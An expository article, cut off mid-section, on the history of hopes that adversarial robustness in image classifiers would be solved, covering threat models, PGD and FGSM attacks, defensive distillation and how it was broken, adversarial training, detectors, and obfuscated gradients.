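# Forecasts that adversarial robustness in image classifiers would be solved

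## What adversarial examples are and what solving them would mean

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers. In 2013 researchers showed that they could make a good classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that a person saw no difference. Between 2014 and 2019 many in the field hoped that better training, more data or larger models would remove this weakness, but it remains. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe neural networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision after more than a decade of work. It is harder to say how wrong the hopes were, because people have used "solved" to mean different things and few of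 those who were hopeful gave probabilities.

### Classifiers and altered images

An image classifier takes in a picture as numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). Developers train the classifier on labelled pictures, using a learning algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it labels most of the pictures correctly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that such a model is useful only if it also works on pictures from outside its training set. Researchers therefore set aside some images for testing. The share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly is its clean accuracy.

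Research in this field often uses two collections of images. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, such as cat, horse and truck, with 10,000 pictures set aside for testing. ImageNet contains millions of larger photographs, which networks commonly process at 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three color values, so a CIFAR-10 picture is 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet picture at that size is 150,528. An attacker can change any of them.

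In most of this research, an adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a model misclassifies it, though a person would still label it correctly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a wider definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles some original. The narrow definition gives researchers something they can measure, but the wider one is closer to what a criminal would do.

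### The threat model

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything, since that attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. Claims about robustness therefore need a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and what they may change and by how much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claimed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

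The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack, such as making a cat come out as a dog). The limit on the change is the perturbation budget, written ε. Researchers mostly measure the change in one of two ways. If δ is the list of changes to the picture's colour values, then

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

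The ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") measure is the largest change to any single value. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value in the image, but each by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the brightness range. On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255.

The ℓ2 measure is straight-line distance. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5. An attacker can use all of it on one colour value, shifting that value by half its range, or spread it evenly over all 3,072 values, shifting each by only about 2.3 steps out of 255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) treats this as a weaker threat than ℓ∞ at 8/255. The arithmetic supports this for changes spread over the whole image, since a change that uses the full ℓ∞ budget on every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A robustness figure is therefore hard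 to interpret without knowing which measure and budget were used.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can at most submit pictures and read the answers. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, also recognises gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its weights. It calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and says the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to study worst-case adversaries. Carlini and colleagues want defences tested against white-box attacks anyway. They cite the principle from cryptography that a defender should never count on the method staying secret, and they add that a model that survives white-box attacks will also survive black-box ones, but not necessarily the reverse.

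### An attack as a search

Trying random changes is a poor way to find a model's mistakes, and attackers use more directed searches. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

What guides them is the loss, the number that training pushes down. The loss is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. An attacker leaves the weights alone and pushes the same number up by changing the picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as a maximisation:

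maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the budget,

where x is the picture, y its correct label and L the loss. With white-box access the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how steeply.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of this type, takes many small steps in that direction. In its ℓ∞ form each step is

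xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ].

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each colour value, up or down. The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss, so the loss itself rises. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the gradient stays positive, four steps take the value to 108. A fifth takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. All 3,072 values move at once, and the attacker computes a new gradient after every step because the best direction for one value depends on the others. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a variant for an ℓ2 budget, in which the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

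PGD can get stuck on a minor peak of the loss, so attackers often run it several times from random starting points inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that their search might have missed isolated higher peaks.

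### Why a measured score is an upper bound

If a model correctly labels 95 of 100 unaltered test images, its clean accuracy is 95%. That figure is realistic. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that two ordinary networks correctly labeled 9,497 and 9,478 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If someone then attacks the 100 images within a budget of 8/255 and the model still labels 70 correctly, its robust accuracy is 70%. Its robustness gap, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, is 25 percentage points. The five images it mislabeled before the attack count as errors in both accuracy figures.

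A model with 70% robust accuracy would be a heavily defended one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, also lists an ordinary network for comparison. In April 2026, that network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, meaning the attack succeeded on every image.

In principle, robust accuracy is the share of test images for which *no* change within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can check that directly for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, that the exact computation is intractable in general and, for the usual budgets, NP-hard (in a class of notoriously hard problems) even for a single-layer network. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images on which the attacks fail. In the worked example, the 25 images that changed label are certain failures, because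 researchers have the altered versions. A better attack could add failures among the 70 images that kept their correct label, but it couldn't remove any of the 25, so the true robust accuracy is 70% or lower.

Published defences are often much weaker than first reported. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-tested 49 of them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has since become the standard test. All but one scored lower than first reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. One defence on RobustBench scores 71.28% against AutoAttack, but 64.20% when the attacker also uses image changes computed on the older network from which the defence derives. Another had the highest AutoAttack score on the list, 75.28%, but fell to 73.10% under attacks adapted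 to its design.

Certified defences also provide a lower bound on robust accuracy. They come with a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size alters the prediction, and the lower bound is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the guarantee covers. For one small network on the leaderboard, the proven lower bound of 32.24% almost meets the upper bound of 32.64%, which is its accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues rank models by the upper bound alone because, they say, the lower bound is far too pessimistic to be informative for most defences.

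### Four meanings of "solved"

The most natural target on a leaderboard is a robust accuracy close to clean accuracy, where the clean accuracy is that of a good undefended model. A small gap between a defended model's own clean and robust accuracy is not enough, since a classifier that answered "cat" to everything would have no gap at all. The certified network just described has a gap of 12 points and the best-ranked model on RobustBench has one of 20 (93.68% clean, 73.71% robust), but nobody would call the certified network closer to a solution. Bunzel shows that papers on defences usually leave out the comparison with an undefended model. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in his data reaches 99.5%, so a defended model with 93.6% is about six points behind before any attack begins.

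Others take "solved" to mean as robust as a person. Carlini and colleagues list this among the common reasons for studying defences, because machines had nearly caught up with people on unaltered images but were far behind on attacked ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the CIFAR-10 images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. They estimate that people would score around 90% on the attacked test set. The budget is supposed to be too small to change what a picture shows, but in roughly a tenth of the test set the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Their human study was small, so the 90% is a rough figure. If it is roughly right, a perfect score at 8/255 is the wrong target, and a model could match human vision while still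 scoring below 100% on the leaderboard.

Under a stricter reading, solving the problem requires proof. The failure of every known attack does not show that the next one will fail, which is why Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal". A certificate would remove that uncertainty. Certifying every possible input is impossible for any classifier that uses more than one label, because if a picture of a cat is gradually blended into one of a dog, the label must change at some point, and pictures near that point are always fragile. A more sensible standard is a certificate for nearly every natural image, at a clean accuracy that people would accept. Even that would cover only the changes named in the threat model. A guarantee for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, for example, does not cover rotating the picture.

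On the practical reading, the problem is solved when no attack is worth an attacker's effort. Gilmer and colleagues argue for this reading most strongly, objecting that work on tiny changes seldom matches what attackers want. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the video or film it off a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the altered picture. On this reading, a defence could meet every leaderboard target and still be useless. A system might also be safe enough in practice even if any white-box attack would defeat its model. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that such a defence may be possible if the owner never releases the model and attackers get few or no queries. Carlini and colleagues grant that resistance to small changes does not carry over to realistic attacks, but they defend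 the benchmark because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. That seems right for attackers with comparable access to the model, and it means that a secure classifier should pass the benchmark, although passing is not enough to show that a classifier is secure.

### Three kinds of forecast

Statements about whether any of this would happen also differ in how much they commit the forecaster to. The most useful ones give a probability for a specific measure and date, for example "a 70% chance that some CIFAR-10 model exceeds 80% robust accuracy at 8/255 by the end of 2022" (an invented case). Given a number of such statements, readers can work out how good the forecaster was.

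A stated expectation gives a direction but no probability. For example, Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their results suggested "secure neural networks are within reach", and described robustness against well-defined classes of attack as a stepping stone towards fully resistant models. The quoted sentence is clearly optimistic, but no later result can strictly refute it because it gives no date and "secure" could have any of the four meanings above.

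A research programme can also suggest an expectation of success. A laboratory that spends years refining one type of defence is betting on it, whatever odds its researchers give in their papers. But this does not always mean that they think success is likely. A long shot can be worth pursuing if the prize is large enough, and some people study robustness to learn how networks differ from human vision, which does not require a fix. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended better training losses, more robust architectures, more data and stronger certificates, but their recommendations included no estimate of the chance that these would be enough.

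Most of the record from 2014 to 2019 consists of expectations and research programmes, so it can't be scored for calibration the way a weather forecaster's predictions can. Saying that "researchers predicted a solution by 2020" would attribute to them a more precise forecast than they made.

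## The first explanations and the fixes they suggested, 2013 to 2016

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who described the weakness, guessed at its cause and suggested two fixes. Over the next three years other researchers proposed a different cause and tried more fixes, some of which at first seemed to work very well. Much of the period's optimism came from the explanations, because knowing the cause made the weakness look easier to fix.

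### A misclassified picture close to every correct one

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that would make a network f give a picture x a chosen wrong label l. In symbols, they wanted to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel value staying in its legal range. This is hard to solve exactly for a neural network. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method guided by gradients, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. The search succeeded on every picture they tried, in networks of several designs. AlexNet, a large network trained on ImageNet, labelled a whole set of slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

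They tested mostly on MNIST, 70,000 black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. With brightness running from 0 to 1, changes chosen to fool the network reduced its accuracy to 0% while averaging only about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly, so the direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size.

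The changes also worked on networks they weren't designed for. In one test the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training pictures in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Test pictures altered to fool the first network raised the second network's error rate to 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate was 43%, against 2.7% for noise. This property, called transfer, lets an attacker build their own model, alter pictures to fool it, and use those pictures against a model they cannot inspect. It also rules out the simplest explanation, that the changes exploit accidental quirks each network picks up from its own training data.

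The findings were puzzling because a network that labels new pictures well should not fail on near-copies of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of extremely low probability. A test set would almost never contain such an example, but the pockets would be dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so one would lie close to nearly every picture. They presented this as a possible explanation and said they did not understand how often such examples occur.

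"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested two fixes. The first was to add adversarial examples to the training data. A small MNIST network trained with a constantly refreshed pool of them misclassified fewer than 1.2% of unaltered test digits, compared with about 1.3% for the best ordinary method the paper cited for a network of that size. The paper gave no figure for how well the network withstood new attacks. The second fix was to limit how much each layer can magnify a change to its input. If the product of these limits is small, a small change to the picture cannot have a large effect on the output. For AlexNet's eight layers, the computed limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product was about 790,000, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. The paper proposed penalising large limits during training but did not test this. Later work on certified defences developed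 the idea.

### The linearity argument

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks were vulnerable because they were too regular, behaving almost like linear functions of their inputs. This was nearly the opposite of the pocket theory, which treated networks as highly irregular functions.

The argument starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the picture, the score becomes

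w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε. The best choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε, which is η = ε · sign(w). Each input then pushes the score the same way. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score shifts by

w·η = ε · m · n.

The budget ε does not depend on the number of inputs, but the shift grows in proportion to it.

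Suppose the average weight size is 0.01 and an attacker changes each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values by 8/255, always in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but together they lower it by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. In a two-class model that converts scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a score of 0.5 means 62% confidence in the first class. Subtracting 0.96 gives −0.46, which means 39% confidence, so the label flips. If the attacker chose each direction at random and the weights were all of size 0.01, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017. This is why classifiers tolerate random noise that is much larger than an adversarial change. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, weights of the same size would give an adversarial shift of about 47.

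Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately build them from parts that behave in nearly linear ways, because such networks are easier to train. They hypothesised that an attack derived from the linear case would therefore damage networks too. The attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of projected gradient descent, as large as the perturbation limit allows. It finds the worst allowed change for a linear two-class model but only approximates it for a neural network. It needs only one gradient, while the earlier L-BFGS search needed many.

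On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, this crude attack raised the error of a linear model for telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, then among the best models for classifying MNIST digits, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits easily after a change of this size. A straight step would not succeed so often if adversarial examples lay in rare pockets of the input space. As a digit moved steadily along the attack direction, the network's class scores changed in almost straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range.

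The argument also offered an explanation of transfer. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that is bad for one is probably bad for another. When the maxout network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A less linear model, made of radial basis function (RBF) units that respond only to inputs near a stored template, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the shared mistakes. They also tested rival ideas. Averaging twelve networks barely helped, since an attack on the whole group still caused 91.1% error. A model trained to represent the digits as well as label them had 97.5% error under attack.

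### Why the diagnosis encouraged hope

The linear explanation gave researchers something to correct, because a linear response comes from the way people design and train networks. They would have had little to work on if adversarial examples were scattered through the space of images for no known reason. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote, "We regard the knowledge of this flaw as an opportunity to fix it." Ordinary training rewards correct labels on the training images but not stable labels on slightly altered versions of them, so the obvious remedy was to reward that stability too. FGSM also made this remedy practical, because developers could use it to generate new adversarial examples at every training step.

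They tried this on MNIST by training on the average of two losses, one for the original digit and one for its attacked version:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y).

Because the gradient depends on the network's current weights, the attacked digits kept changing as the network learned. The maxout network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version averaged 0.782% over five runs. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, and the error rate under attack was 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another.

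The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, a large improvement, with no apparent loss of accuracy on clean digits. But people have no trouble with this task, and the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that the model had become "somewhat resistant".

Their diagnosis also gave reasons for doubt. If networks train well because they are nearly linear, making them less linear may make them harder to train. The RBF model had 55.4% error under attack, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, which was at least a sign that something was wrong. However, it generalised poorly, and every deeper network the researchers built along similar lines that was resistant enough to matter had high error even on its training data. They hoped that better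 optimisation methods might remove this conflict "in the long run", but near the end of the paper they wrote that "one may also conclude that the model families we use are intrinsically flawed." They gave no date or probability for either outcome.

### What a network can represent and what it can learn

Goodfellow and colleagues based their hope on the universal approximation theorem. It states that a network with at least one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can match essentially any function as closely as desired, provided that the layer has enough units. A large enough network can therefore give a constant answer around each training picture while giving different pictures different answers, which a linear model cannot do. Since some setting of the weights would produce a robust classifier, they concluded that singling out deep networks as vulnerable was somewhat misguided.

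They noted that the theorem leaves open whether any training algorithm can find those weights. The number of units required might also be impractically large. And a function that is constant around every *training* picture can still be wrong around new ones, so robustness on unseen pictures might require much more data. The theorem shows only that the mathematics of networks doesn't rule out a solution.

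In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues cited the theorem as showing that some network would converge to a resistant function if trained on enough samples. The theorem does not support this claim about training.

### Defensive distillation

The defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed became one of the best known of the period. It adapts distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one, and relies on the last step of a classifier, in which the softmax function turns the class scores, or logits, into probabilities:

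pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. For two classes with logits of 10 and 5, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at T = 100.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training picture. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then uses these probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature. When the second network goes into use, the defender sets its temperature back to 1.

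Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to stop the network from overfitting its training data. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradients that attackers follow. Their intuition was that this lower sensitivity would stay in the weights after the temperature returned to 1, though they said this needed further formal analysis.

The test attack made large changes to a small share of a picture's pixels, at most 112 of 784 on MNIST, and tried to get each of 100 pictures classified as each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at temperature T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation also shrank gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰.

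Papernot and colleagues went beyond these figures and wrote that defensive distillation "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers". They reasoned that existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model, and that an attacker who knew about the defence had no clear way to exploit that knowledge. In their conclusion they said the work "lays out a new foundation for securing systems based on deep learning". This is praise for a method, and it would be unfair to read it as a forecast that the problem would soon be solved. The claim about an arms race is closer to a testable prediction, because it concerns what attackers would be able to do. They also warned that the defence might be vulnerable to other attacks, including FGSM, though they thought it would probably help against those too.

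In July 2016, defensive distillation seemed to work. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that FGSM succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST digits against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against one distilled at T = 100.

### Why distillation had seemed to work

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence by slightly changing the attack its creators had tested it on. Their version made the distilled network assign 96.4% of MNIST digits to a chosen wrong class by changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed about 45 pixels. They cautioned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

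They traced the apparent robustness to the change of temperature. During training at T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, and the network compensates by learning logits about 100 times larger. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. When the temperature goes back to 1, the logits are no longer divided, so what would have been a gap of 5 between two logits is now a gap of 500, and the losing class gets a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers that the software used cannot represent anything below roughly 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both this probability and the gradient to zero, which leaves an attack that follows the gradient with no direction to move in.

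None of this makes the nearest misclassified images much more distant from the original. An attacker who knows about the defence can divide the logits by T before computing the gradient, which restores the gradient and leaves the order of the classes unchanged. Papernot and colleagues had taken the tiny gradients as a sign of a smoother classifier, but they came from an overconfident output layer, an effect researchers call gradient masking.

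In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks, one for each of three ways of measuring the change to a picture. All three succeeded on every picture tried against distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, with randomly chosen target classes, distillation raised the average ℓ∞ change only from 0.013 to 0.023 of the brightness range, or from about 3 to about 6 steps out of 255. Both are below the limit of 8/255 that later became usual. Adversarial examples made on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one if the undefended network was confident enough in the wrong class, so an attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients.

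Carlini and Wagner said they did not know why dividing the logits by T failed to make FGSM effective again. This makes little difference to the verdict, since an attacker can choose a different method. They also connected distillation's failure to the dispute about what causes adversarial examples. Distillation might have helped if adversarial examples were blind spots left by overfitting, but its failure was less surprising under the linearity argument.

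The prediction about an arms race had lasted about eight months, but the defence stayed in the literature for longer. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, classed it as gradient masking but still gave it its own entry because it was so popular. Members of the original team later revised the method to get round the masking problem. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), they still thought its main appeal was that the defender need not generate adversarial examples.

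### Adversarial training on ImageNet

The other main fix, adversarial training, had so far worked only on small pictures. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried it on ImageNet with Inception v3, a large image classifier. They replaced 16 of the 32 training pictures in each batch with attacked versions. They chose each picture's budget at random, up to 16/255, because a network trained at one budget became robust only at that budget.

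Kurakin and colleagues first found a flaw in the test itself. A network trained on FGSM examples labelled 76.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 88.7% of pictures attacked with FGSM at 8/255, although an attack should lower accuracy. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and a single step alters the picture so predictably that the network had learned to recover the label from the alteration. They called this label leaking. They also rechecked the MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked labels too, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test digits, too few to explain its improvement.

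For their main experiments they therefore used an attack that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so it does not need the correct label. They tested the trained network against this attack and against attacks that take many small steps. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
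| Unaltered pictures | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

Adversarial training almost closed the gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under the one-step attack, and it lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It gave practically no benefit against the multi-step attacks, and against one of them the defended network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Anyone who saw only the first two rows of the table could have thought the problem was nearly solved.

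These figures also limit the linearity argument. If the network's response were linear within the budget, one full step would do as much damage as many small ones. Even in the ordinary network, a single step towards the least likely class reduced accuracy to 27.2%, and many small steps reduced it to 1.8%, so the response must curve considerably. Near-linear behaviour can explain why a one-step attack works so often, but a network trained to resist that step can still be vulnerable in other directions.

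Kurakin and colleagues reported the failure but saw some indirect protection in the fact that multi-step examples transferred less well between models. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 at 16/255, 56% also fooled a second copy, compared with 13% for the multi-step attack towards the least likely class. The most damaging examples would therefore be harder to use in black-box attacks, though not in white-box ones. They described adversarial training as "the method that provides the most security of any known defense", a comparison with the alternatives available in 2016.

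They also tried training on multi-step examples, but this took a lot of computation, reduced clean accuracy significantly and did not make the network robust. They offered one possible reason: "It is possible that much larger models are necessary to achieve robustness". Their experiments gave this some support. When they varied the width of the network from half to double the normal size, wider networks trained adversarially came closer to matching their clean accuracy under attack. The widest nearly matched it under one-step attacks, but under multi-step attacks the trend was less regular and no network came close. The remark about size was a conjecture, and they did not estimate how large a model would have to be or say whether size would be enough. Within a year Mądry and colleagues had made multi-step training work on smaller images, using networks with more capacity.

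## Defences announced and broken, 2017 to 2020

Researchers published many more defences after distillation failed, and a small group of others began re-testing them. Three re-tests, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, are the main evidence on whether the defences worked as claimed. Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break distillation, worked on all three.

Some researchers in the field doubted early on that defenders would catch up. In February 2017 Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who had both proposed defences themselves, published a blog post entitled "Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?" They concluded that attacking was easier for the time being, though they did not call defence hopeless. They argued that researchers could not prove a defence works without a theory of how attackers find adversarial examples, and that nobody had a good one. They also pointed out that a model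 has to behave well on every possible input, but its training covers only a tiny part of them. Less than two years earlier, Papernot had co-written the claim that distillation would not start an arms race.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 some researchers had settled for trying to detect altered pictures, so that a system could refuse to label them if it could not label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any.

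"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial inputs against three kinds of attacker: one who did not know the detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its type but not its trained weights. Six of the ten did much worse than believed even against the attacker who did not know about them. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

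One detector was a network retrained with an eleventh class, "adversarial", for altered digits. It caught 98.5% of attacked MNIST digits when the attack targeted the original network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network instead, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the change to the digits rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Where the detector was a separate network, they folded it into the classifier. Let Z₁ to Z_N be the classifier's scores for its N classes, and let D be the detector's score, which is positive when it raises an alarm. They added one more score,

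Z_{N+1} = (D + 1) · max(Z₁, …, Z_N).

If the largest class score is positive, this extra score exceeds it exactly when D is positive. To make the combined system choose a particular wrong class, an ordinary attack must therefore also avoid triggering the detector. The attack succeeded every time against one detector on MNIST, with changes about 10% larger than before.

The original tests had often used weak attacks. A detector that used the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple method. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from a stronger attack that did not try to evade it, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and attacked images that existed in MNIST but not in CIFAR-10. The difference arose because MNIST digits sit in the middle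 of a blank frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and attacks tended to change them.

Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on one detector failed. The detector measured how much a network's answer varied when parts of the network were switched off at random, and it still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a badly scaled loss function, which they then abandoned. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the defence worked.

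All ten detectors were evaded, but some were harder to evade than others. One detector, which compared a picture's inner representation with those of the training pictures, raised the average change needed to evade it on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the change. It was useless on CIFAR-10, where it rated the altered picture as more natural than the original in 80% of cases.

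### Stop signs and a printed turtle

Other optimists accepted that the weakness was real but thought it would seldom matter outside a computer. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued this in July 2017 in *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They printed altered stop signs and photographed them from various distances and angles, as a camera on a moving car would see them. The networks identified the signs correctly in most of the photographs. They suggested that a car would misread such a sign only within a narrow range of distances, and that adversarial examples might well have little practical importance if nobody could build one that worked under most viewing conditions.

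The condition failed within weeks. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues described how to make examples that survive a change of viewpoint, and they 3D-printed a toy turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. Their method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), replaces the loss on one picture with an average over many versions of it:

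average over t of L(t(x + δ), y),

where each t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of scale or a change of lighting. The attacker follows the gradient of this average and so finds a change that works across the whole range.

The turtle settled the general question that Lu and colleagues had asked, but not the one in their title, because it fooled a classifier that gives one label to a whole picture, whereas a car needs a detector that finds objects in a moving scene.

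### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) soon found a second use for the averaging method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined the nine papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means the defence denied an attacker a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. Distillation had done something similar as an unintended result of its arithmetic. Athalye and colleagues described three ways in which defences obfuscate gradients.

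Gradients are *shattered* when a defence contains a step with no usable slope. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. A value of 100 becomes 96, and so does a value of 101, so the computed slope is zero and the attacker appears to have no influence on the output. But 96 is close to 100, and the rounding step as a whole behaves much like doing nothing. If g is such a step and f the classifier behind it, the attacker runs the picture through both as usual, and when computing the gradient pretends that g(x) = x:

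∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

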